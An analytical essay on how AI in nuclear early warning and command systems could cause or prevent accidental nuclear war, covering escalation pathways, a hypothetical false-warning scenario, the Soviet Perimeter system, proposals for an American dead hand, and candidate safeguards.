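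Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when it is intended, as when a leader uses a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but does not foresee that the act will cross the other side's threshold, as when a pilot bombs a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear warning system. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as retaliation for an attack that is not happening.

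A single malfunction can lead to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. Suppose one side's targeting software mistakes a nuclear missile launcher for a conventional one, and an aircraft destroys it. This escalation is accidental. The other side concludes that its nuclear forces are being hunted and moves the rest out of their bases to protect them. The first side sees this as preparation for a launch, so the escalation is inadvertent. If the first side then decides to fire before the other side can, it escalates deliberately. An investigator who looked only at that decision would miss the role of the software.

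The political scientist James Johnson is most concerned with inadvertent escalation. According to Zatsepina's summary of his argument in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), the danger comes from systems that work as designed but still misread the other side's signals.

### The accident argument, premise by premise

Writers on AI and nuclear risk rarely set out the whole argument that a malfunction could cause a nuclear war. It has five premises:

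1. A state relies on an AI component in its nuclear command system, or in something that informs it.
2. The component makes a serious error.
3. Nobody catches the error in time.
4. Leaders act on it.
5. The adversary's response makes the conflict nuclear.

If the leaders launch nuclear weapons, the war is nuclear before the adversary responds, and that response determines how large the war becomes.

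The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. It also reports that General Cotton told a 2024 conference that Strategic Command was "exploring all possible technologies" to modernise the nuclear command, control and communications network. The Pentagon also faces political pressure to expand its use of AI. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) urges it to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, though not to reduce human involvement in launch decisions.

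In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst Peter Singer (2026) doubts that armed forces want AI for nuclear decisions. He argues that they need it to find moving targets in a fast conventional war, whereas nuclear planners aim mostly at large targets chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, although a secret nuclear project would be unlikely to appear in published requests. It is also little evidence about the use of AI in warning and intelligence, where reliance on AI would be enough for a malfunction to contribute to nuclear war.

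Over enough years, an AI component in nuclear command, control and communications is almost certain to make a serious error. The lack of real data on nuclear war makes errors more likely, but Geist and Lohn point out that people have no experience of nuclear war to learn from either. A sceptic can therefore accept that the component will err and ask whether it errs more often than the officers or older software it replaces.

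Whether AI raises the overall risk depends on the answer to that question, but a single error could start a war even if the component errs less often than a person. Participants in the RAND workshops behind Geist and Lohn's study agreed that the riskiest period comes just after a new capability enters use, before anyone knows its limits. A component that is safer than people in the long run could therefore be more dangerous than them in its first few years.

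Shanahan fears that an error in one model will spread through connected systems and that stress and haste will amplify it, creating tightly coupled feedback loops that distort what leaders see. In the past, however, officers recognised all four of the best-known false alarms within minutes.

Four successes are weak evidence, however. A checking process that failed half the time would still catch four errors in a row about one time in sixteen. The many lesser false alarms that officers caught strengthen the record. But that record would not apply to a state that routed all its sensor data through one network, because its officers would have nothing to check the network's output against.

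Singer argues that no political leader would defer to a machine on the most important decision of their life. Leaders tend to be very confident in their own judgement, voters would punish anyone who proposed handing nuclear decisions to AI, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Wehsener and colleagues found some support for this in a tabletop exercise, where players discounted advice from AI tools and trusted human sources more.

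But leaders can act on a machine's error without knowing that a machine made it. The American commanders who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 reportedly thought they were acting on an analyst's report. Wehsener and colleagues suspect that distrust may fade as officials get used to AI, and Geist and Lohn's workshop participants seemed to divide by generation over whether leaders would accept a computer's influence on nuclear decisions. Leaders also need much less conviction to order missiles dispersed or a radar bombed than to order a launch, and either order could still start the escalation.

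A state that detects real nuclear missiles coming towards it will very probably retaliate. If the mistaken act was conventional, escalation to nuclear war is much less certain, and the argument is weakest here. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but it has not used nuclear weapons.

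The Ukrainian case is only partly reassuring. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers had no reason to think that losing a radar meant a Ukrainian nuclear strike was coming. If an American missile had destroyed the radar, they might well have expected an American nuclear strike to follow.

### Five pathways

The most discussed pathway is a false warning of attack in a state that is ready to launch before incoming missiles land. Geist and Lohn trace the problem to a contradiction in deterrence. Governments prepare to launch under attack to make retaliation certain, but this creates the risk that they will retaliate for a "phantom assault". Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the danger varies between states. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their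 launchers in peacetime, although the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning.

AI could push a state onto this pathway before any warning system fails. In the 2000s Russia relied increasingly on mobile missiles because they were hard for an enemy to find. Geist and Lohn think that fear of improved American tracking later helped persuade Russian leaders to invest in the Sarmat, a large missile in a fixed silo. A silo is unlikely to survive a direct attack without an active defence system, so its owner is under pressure to fire early. Fear of AI-enabled tracking therefore makes an error in an AI warning system more dangerous.

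False confidence about what the enemy intends could also lead to nuclear war. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether a leader is bluffing. AI is good at puzzles because physics determines the answer, but it has to infer intentions from actions. Zatsepina thinks this is even harder because states have different ideas of deterrence. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity in peace and war that combines military and non-military pressure. A model built on Western assumptions might therefore misclassify a Russian attempt at intimidation as the start of an attack. Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about the software Russia uses.

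Relying on a computer in this way has a precedent. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, reported that the KGB had used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. The model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a single score, with the United States fixed at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45, close to the 40 at which the Soviet Union would count as dangerously inferior. The model gave frightened officials a precise-looking number for something nobody could measure, but it did not cause a war, and nobody has shown how much Soviet leaders relied on it.

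Communications could also fail, or leaders could stop trusting them. If software monitoring a command network wrongly reported that an enemy had penetrated it, a leader who feared losing contact with the missile forces might authorize commanders to launch on their own. More people could then start a war by mistake, each with less information than the leader had, and the leader might be unable to withdraw the permission. Wehsener and colleagues warn that interference with command systems could make commanders more tempted to use their weapons before losing them. They cite Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda's distinction between arrangements that fail safe, where a breakdown prevents a launch, and those that fail deadly, where a breakdown makes a launch more likely.

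Some states have planned for nuclear weapons to be used even if their leaders cannot give the order. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union reportedly considered fully automatic retaliation but settled on Perimeter, which would pass launch authority to field commanders and keep a person in the loop. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system, so a false report of such an attack could be as dangerous as a false report of incoming missiles. Leaders have much less reason to delegate launch authority if their state has several independent communication links and submarines at sea.

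An error in a conventional war could also lead to nuclear war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment described the underlying problem, entanglement, in a 2018 article. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles and can alert missile defences, so an enemy in a conventional war has a reason to blind them. The United States would also lose part of its nuclear warning and might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

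Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI could amplify this risk by making conventional operations against shared systems more likely to succeed, or by making either side believe that they would. A targeting error could do the same damage. Russia's Iskander launcher can carry conventional or nuclear missiles, so even software that identified the launcher more accurately could fail to distinguish which kind it was carrying. The consequences would probably be worst for India, Pakistan or North Korea, whose smaller arsenals would make them feel less secure after losing a few launchers.

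Finally, the automated systems of two states could react to each other. Singer notes that no state will reveal what its military AI can really do, so rival systems will probably first interact in a real confrontation. Johnson's 2023 book *AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China over Taiwan. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, before they recovered.

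Two systems that each look harmless could be dangerous together. In a hypothetical example, country A's system answers every move by country B with one 1.2 times as strong, and B's system answers with a move 0.9 times as strong. Each full round makes the confrontation 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as intense, so it doubles in nine rounds. Officials would have nine days to notice if a round takes a day, but only nine minutes if it takes a minute. If B's figure were 0.8 instead, the product would be 0.96 and the confrontation would die down. A could test its own system for years without learning which of these would happen, because B keeps its figure secret.

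During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall in prices. Paul Scharre has pointed out that no referee can call such a pause in war. But no state is known to let software launch nuclear weapons, so people would have to take over before a loop of escalating automated responses led to nuclear use. They would then face a crisis they had not chosen and might not understand.

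### Forged evidence and mutual suspicion

Forged media could make any of these errors harder to correct. Shanahan imagines an adversary fabricating a crisis statement by a political or military leader, or using language models to manipulate warning indicators. Singer writes that AI-generated material has already misled heads of state, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images and spread them online. A forgery is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, since it produces no missile tracks. It is more dangerous if it seems to confirm a warning that officers already have.

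Forgeries, like corrupted data, also make people doubt true evidence. Wehsener and colleagues call the advantage this gives an attacker a "liar's dividend". In a nuclear crisis, a leader who truthfully phones to say that no attack is under way might not be believed.

Even mistaken suspicion about the other side's AI can do harm. Shanahan thinks that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. Officers who believe that a machine controls the enemy's missiles have less reason to expect restraint. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its rivals in a first strike. A state that believes its rival is close to such a lead will be more likely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an attack.

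### A hypothetical false warning, minute by minute

In this hypothetical scenario, countries A and B have been fighting a conventional war at sea for ten days. Both have nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines, and both can launch under attack. A uses a neural network to merge its satellite and radar data.

| Minute | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sunlight on high clouds over one of B's submarine patrol areas looks like three rocket plumes. A's network reports an attack with 96 per cent confidence. | An analyst looks at the original images and recognises the clouds. |
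| 1 | The network passes the three positions to the radar software, which then treats faint echoes from space debris as missiles. The display reads "radar confirmed". | The radar software works without seeing the satellite report. |
| 3 | Two command posts compare their displays and find that they agree, because both receive the same merged picture. | One post has a direct feed from the radar. |
| 4 | An intelligence summary says that B's leaders have left their capital. They are on a scheduled visit, but the language model that drafted the summary left this out. | The summary is marked as AI-written, and someone checks it. |
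| 6 | A's leader joins the conference. Officers expect impact at minute 15. They can launch the first silo missiles within a minute of an order but need four minutes to launch them all, so the leader has until minute 11. | An adviser explains that all the evidence has passed through one network. |
| 8 | B's government denies the attack by telephone. A forged video of B's leader announcing it is already spreading, and A's officials believe the video. | Officials give the direct line more weight than the video. |
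| 9 | Any missiles should now be visible to another radar, which uses separate software. It detects nothing, and its crew report a possible fault. | The crew report that they see no missiles. |
| 11 | The leader orders a launch from the silos. | The leader waits, knowing that A's submarines can still retaliate. |
| 12 | The first of A's missiles leave their silos, and B's satellites detect them. | Nothing can now prevent a nuclear attack on B. |
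| 15 | Nothing lands in A. Its leader tells B that the launch was a mistake, but nobody can recall the missiles. | B could still limit its retaliation. |

The leader's decision at minute 11 is the most dependable of the measures that could have stopped the launch, because it does not require anyone to spot the error. By waiting, A could lose its silos but would still be able to retaliate. Waiting would be much harder for a state without submarines or other forces that could survive an attack.

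The many checks that fail in a row in this scenario do not fail independently, so it is less far-fetched than it may seem. One network produced the alarm, the radar confirmation and the agreement between the command posts. The war made officials more willing to believe the summary and the video, and to dismiss an empty radar screen as a fault. In peacetime the same alarm might well have ended at minute 3, when someone asked why B would attack.

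### What the main studies think drives the risk

Geist and Lohn focus mainly on how rivals perceive a system's capabilities. Their main example is a system that tracks mobile missiles. RAND's model suggested it would be hard to use even if the tracking worked, because the launchers can move while a weapon is in flight. An attacker would need three large or five smaller submarine-launched warheads, with a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. A rival unsure how well the system works may still add missiles or prepare to fire earlier. Geist and Lohn therefore think a nearly working capability could be more dangerous than a fully working one.

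They also report a disagreement among their experts that later writers have not settled. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to change much. "Alarmists" thought that even a system that barely worked would be enough to frighten a rival, and that it could fail in use. "Subversionists" expected the enemy to be able to fool the system. This ability could be stabilising if it reassured a state that its missiles were safe, or destabilising if it convinced an attacker that a first strike would go unnoticed.

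In the SIPRI report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin and colleagues (2020) trace the risk to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe. They think AI makes this worse because it is a component of many systems and not a weapon that inspectors can count. A rival has to guess what the software can do, and the next update may change that. They are more sceptical about particular technologies, such as drones for finding submarines. Naval experts doubt that drones could find them in the open ocean, where water distorts the signals that sensors need. But drones could watch the narrow passages that submarines have to use, which is a greater worry for China, France, India and Britain because they have few nuclear-armed submarines.

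Johnson gives more weight to how people and machines interpret a crisis. According to Zatsepina, Johnson thinks AI's effect on escalation depends less on its technical capacity than on how others perceive its purpose. Johnson also warns against assuming that advice free of human emotion will be more rational, since the data on nuclear crises is incomplete. This account explains how a war could begin without a technical fault, but it is hard to test, and Johnson acknowledges that work on the subject involves some speculation.

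*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by Stokes, Kahl and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the most practical account. It divides the subject into nuclear command systems, the wider nuclear balance, and conventional systems entangled with nuclear risks. In each area, they argue, the danger depends on the role people play, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. An official could assess a particular system against these three factors. In the scenario, for example, people had plenty of authority, but the merging network was a single point of failure.

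The studies differ partly because they address different risks. Geist and Lohn's tracking system and Boulanin and colleagues' submarine-hunting drones threaten stability when they work, or appear to work. They increase the pressure to fire early even without an accident, and that pressure makes malfunctions elsewhere more dangerous. The CNAS questions about people and single points of failure are more directly relevant to accidents. All four bodies of work rely mainly on expert judgement, workshops and reasoning from past crises, because nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which modern AI played a documented part.

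### Politics as the trigger

Some specialists think politics, rather than AI, would trigger a nuclear war. Lora Saalman, a co-author of SIPRI's 2020 report, said when it was published that AI technologies were unlikely to be the trigger, and that regional trends, geopolitical tensions and misread signals also mattered (quoted in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*). Singer likewise expects people to start any nuclear war, but thinks AI is making this more likely by fuelling an arms race, misleading people, and enabling weapons that leave less time to decide. Hypersonic gliders, for instance, are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but the defender may detect them much later because they can manoeuvre around sensors.

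An example with invented figures shows why tension matters. Suppose an AI component has just made a serious error, and a state spends 1 per cent of its time in crisis.

| Conditions | Nobody catches it | Leaders act on it | The conflict goes nuclear | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Crisis | 30% | 30% | 80% | About 1 in 14 |

If errors are equally likely at any time, the average chance that one leads to nuclear war is 0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.072 = 0.00077, or about 1 in 1,300. Crises account for 94 per cent of that risk, although they take up only 1 per cent of the time. Averaging each column separately and then multiplying the averages would give only about a ninth of that figure, because a crisis makes every step more likely at once.

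On these figures, Saalman and Singer are right that tension matters greatly, since halving the time spent in crisis would cut the risk by 47 per cent. But halving the number of serious errors would cut it by 50 per cent, so the component matters just as much, even if nobody would call it the trigger.

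## The case that AI would make accidents less likely

Some specialists think AI could reduce the number of serious errors in nuclear warning and command. They compare AI with the tired officers and ageing software that nuclear forces rely on now, because no perfect system is available. Most also want a person to make any decision to launch, so their case does not depend on the much less popular argument for automating retaliation.

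### Errors that people make

People have caused false alarms without AI. In 1962, radar operators mistook a test tape for a missile from Cuba. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Software does not get tired, so it can check the ten-thousandth harmless event as carefully as the first.

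In *Nukes and AI*, Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, would choose a driverless Waymo over an ordinary human driver every time, and likewise expects AI to do much intelligence work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, thought this was probably right about intelligence work, but did not extend it to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which depends on a president's political judgement.

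The comparison with cars is fair in principle, but missile warning has no comparable record. Waymo's cars have driven many millions of miles on public roads, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

### Better warnings

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on technology at the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial to our early warning systems and detection capabilities". He thinks AI has to be present throughout nuclear command, as long as the president still decides whether to launch.

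Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could make accidents less likely. American warning systems already use highly automated processing of infrared and radar data. AI could also compare a new signal with records of earlier launches, and add intelligence about the readiness of the enemy's forces or where its submarines usually patrol. Long accepts that AI might raise a false alarm, but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the current semi-automated system.

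Past false alarms lend this argument some support. Software that matched radar tracks with launch notices could have identified the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 within moments. In 1983, a program that accounted for the sun's predictable position might have marked the satellite's alarm as doubtful. But it is easy to design a check for a mistake that has already happened, and ordinary software without AI could probably have made both checks.

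Suppose that better merging of sensor data cut false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred, without missing more attacks. In the earlier example of a warning system, an alarm would still be false 91 per cent of the time, because attacks are so rare. But officers would face a tenth as many false alarms, which is a large gain. They could lose it again by trusting each alarm more:

risk from false alarms = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

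If AI cut false alarms tenfold but the chance of acting on one rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the overall risk would be unchanged. Officers could also lose the benefit by ignoring the improved system. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) warned of both overconfidence in algorithms and "algorithm aversion", in which people trust them less than they should.

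One drawback of Long's idea of adding intelligence on readiness is that both sides tend to put forces on alert in a crisis, often as a precaution. A system that counted this as evidence of an attack would be most prone to false alarms during a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to believe them.

Software also cannot merge data that no sensor has collected. Russia may have had four working early-warning satellites in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a page by the researcher Pavel Podvig on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Four should be enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Adding six satellites might improve Russian early warning more than any algorithm would.

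Neither McGuire nor Long gives a false-alarm rate for the existing warning system or for one with AI added. So while it is reasonable to expect AI to reduce false alarms, nobody has publicly demonstrated that it would.

### More time to decide

US Strategic Command is the most prominent supporter of using AI to speed up decisions. In 2025 testimony, General Cotton promised faster decisions and also said that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as Peters reports. According to Vaddi, speed might make a president more careful, because with a few more minutes and better information, the president could weigh retaliating at once against riding out the attack.

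In the earlier example, a 15-minute warning left the president five minutes to decide. If AI cut the other steps from ten minutes to seven, the president would have eight minutes, or 60 per cent more time. But AI could not shorten the wait for radar confirmation.

Faster analysis gives the president more time to decide before the missile lands, unless someone uses the minutes saved for another purpose. The president might instead decide as soon as the assessment arrives, or planners might use the time to add more options. Long warns that generating options quickly could make the decision harder.

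Faster processing with AI could also create the rushed decisions it is meant to prevent, by giving a government time to launch on an unconfirmed warning when it previously had none. Suppose a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes eight minutes to arrive and the steps before a decision take ten. Leaders cannot retaliate before impact, so they will know whether the attack is real before they can respond. If AI cuts those steps to six minutes, leaders have two minutes in which they could launch before the attack is confirmed.

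More than 60 specialists discussed these questions at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026. One panellist said delay can help calm a crisis because diplomacy and other human contacts take time. Others accepted that AI might improve warning, but feared that faster systems would leave less time to talk and correct mistakes. No published exercise appears to show what happens to the time that AI saves. An exercise could measure this fairly easily by recording when the assessment reaches the leader and when the leader gives an order.

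### Faults and intrusions

The most convincing claim is that AI would improve maintenance. Long expects AI to predict equipment failures, keep cryptographic keys and software up to date, and perhaps prevent errors like those of August 2007, when US Air Force crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The meeting's organisers also recommend using AI first for maintenance, anomaly detection and the search for weaknesses that a hacker could use.

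AI is well suited to predicting part failures and finding software flaws because engineers can check the results by testing the part or reproducing the flaw. A mistake usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection. AI already finds many flaws in ordinary software, which is good reason to expect it to find some in old command networks, though no armed force has published results from such a network.

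This advantage is smaller for software that watches a live network for intruders, because a false report could be dangerous in a crisis. The software would be much safer in peacetime, when engineers have weeks to investigate a report.

### Knowing the opponent better

Some Chinese scholars expect AI to reduce misjudgement between rivals. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argue that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2022, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University added that AI could make early warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements.

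Chen and Zhu also warn that reconnaissance which reassures one state can find another state's mobile missiles, and they report that American work on tracking such missiles has increased Chinese and Russian concern. McGuire is enthusiastic about AI in early warning but doubts that missile submarines can stay hidden for another five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the ability to detect them is close. Lu Chuanying thinks that the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt its decisions in an emergency.

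These Chinese writings are arguments that are not backed by tests of a warning system. Long cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and thinks machine learning may reduce the risk of such mistakes. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. Software might have detected the conflict by comparing several databases, but probably not if it only recognised buildings in satellite images.

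Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants AI to predict how an adversary would respond to an attack. As an illustration, he imagines a model that forecasts China's reaction if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. His invented figures are a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent for no response, 10 per cent for a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent for one on Hawaii. Peters would treat such a forecast as only one input to a commander's decision.

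Peters concludes that leaving such models unused would be irresponsible if they can forecast an adversary's reactions more accurately than people can. This is hard to dispute, but whether they can is very hard to test. If the true chance of a nuclear response to such an attack were 10 per cent, there would still be a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 similar attacks would lead to no nuclear response. Even 20 cases would therefore not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk, and there has never been an attack of this kind on China. Researchers can test models on other political events, where the older language models in Spiro's study did much worse than human forecasters.

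### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

None of these claims requires a machine that can launch weapons. The argument for automating retaliation rests on the fear that an attack would kill a country's leaders or arrive before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, for this purpose.

The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. As Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes it, Perimeter worked in four steps:

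1. In a crisis, the general staff sent part of the missiles' unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow, which switched the system on.
2. Instruments watched for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communication with the general staff.
3. If they registered both, the equipment composed a launch order and transmitted it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which could launch without their crews.

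On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the system. A communications rocket from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

Accounts differ on how much choice people had. Blair writes that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, who could presumably have refused to use it.

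Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Because the system needed to detect actual explosions, a false alarm such as one caused by sunlit clouds could not have set it off. This is the best historical argument that automation can relieve the pressure to fire early, but no public record shows a Soviet leader using Perimeter in this way.

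The system had its own accident risk, which Blair called "impossible to know" but clearly higher in a nuclear crisis, when leaders would switch it on and communications are most likely to fail.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported only that the Perimeter system might still exist. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later said it had been improved and was working. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, but this does not establish whether Perimeter now contains any AI.

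### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive six minutes after its launch. They considered forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, and weapons that would put adversaries under the same time pressure. They proposed a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

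*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) sets out a revised plan. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system would find the closest of these scenarios. In manual mode, it would show the president the response chosen for that scenario, and in automatic mode it would authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each stage, and a person would step in if they did not.

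The manual mode has some appeal, because a president who had already considered the options calmly might choose better under stress. The automatic mode is much more prone to accidents than Perimeter, since it would act on a warning before anything had exploded. It would find a closest match for any warning, including a false one. Different algorithms can make the same mistake, particularly if they learn from the same simulated attacks. If they disagreed, the plan would fall back on the hurried human decision it was designed to avoid.

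O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Many supporters of AI in warning systems agree. McGuire told ChinaTalk that removing the human decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because American crews can be expected to carry out a valid order. McGuire thinks Russia automated because its leaders did not trust their people to carry out such an order. Long adds that the Soviet Union had no clear line of succession.

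### Whether automation makes threats work

Automation might also appeal to an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A computer does not fear retaliation, so handing it the decision may make a leader's threat easier to believe. Strategists compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

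Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain with two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version people kept control of the weapons, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

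| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower; strong opposition to defiance rose from 11% to 20% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

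In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), written for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz reported that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects. The second used milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The result for MPs matters most because they are closest to power, but nine points amounts to only about ten of them, and a survey is very different from a real crisis. It is unclear why MPs became more cautious without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

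Even if automation makes the threat more credible, it also makes it more likely to be carried out. Suppose there is a 45 per cent chance that NATO defies the threat, and a 39 per cent chance that Putin then carries it out, which was the MPs' average estimate. Automation lowers the chance of defiance by nine points, but the machine always carries out the threat if NATO defies it, so the overall chance that the threat is carried out rises from about 18 per cent to 36 per cent.

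Chance of nuclear use without automation: 0.45 × 0.39 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

Chance of nuclear use with automation: 0.36 × 1 = 0.36, or 36 per cent

Automation doubles the danger in this example. To keep the danger the same, it would have to make defiance 27 percentage points less likely, three times the effect among MPs. A false alarm could also trigger an automatic launch when NATO had done nothing. If the warning system produced one false alarm every ten years, switching on the automatic launch system for a month would add a 1 in 120 chance of an accidental nuclear strike.

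An aggressor might accept the risk of an accident, because fear of one could persuade the other side to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for an adversary that is tempted to build such a system, but they do not recommend building one.

### People with AI and people without it

Supporters and critics of using AI for warning both need to compare how often people who use AI misjudge an event with how often similar people without it misjudge the same event, given the same time. The comparison has to include real attacks dismissed as well as false alarms believed, because a crew can reduce either error by making more of the other. Measuring the accuracy of the AI alone is not enough. The radiologists in Agarwal's study, for example, did no better on average with an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists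 meeting also wanted more testing of people and AI as a team.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for missile warning. Researchers have studied automation bias in West Point cadets and have put volunteers in a position like Petrov's with an AI adviser. These experiments test how readily people follow a machine, but they cannot provide error rates for trained warning crews. Armed forces may have better figures that they keep secret.

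Researchers could use a simulator for a first test of whether AI helps crews judge alarms correctly. If crews misjudged 10 per cent of simulated alarms without AI and 5 per cent with it, researchers would need about 430 alarms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each crew judged many alarms, because one crew's mistakes are likely to resemble each other. The result would apply only to the kinds of alarm the simulator's designers had thought of.

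## Proposed safeguards and what each would prevent

Nobody has shown whether warning crews misjudge fewer alarms with AI than without it, but armed forces are adopting it. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

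Thirty specialists who met in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The proposals for filling this gap range from bans to hotlines, and each would prevent some failures but not others.

### Barring AI from some functions

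In 2023 Saltini proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopt a moratorium to keep large language models and similar systems out of the riskiest areas of nuclear command. Officials would identify these areas by scoring each proposed use on the model (how easy it is to interpret, how versatile and how reliable) and on what it would do. Using AI to monitor equipment or route messages counts as low impact, and using it to analyse sensor data as moderate. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis or detecting preparations for a launch is high impact, and autonomous retaliation is very high.

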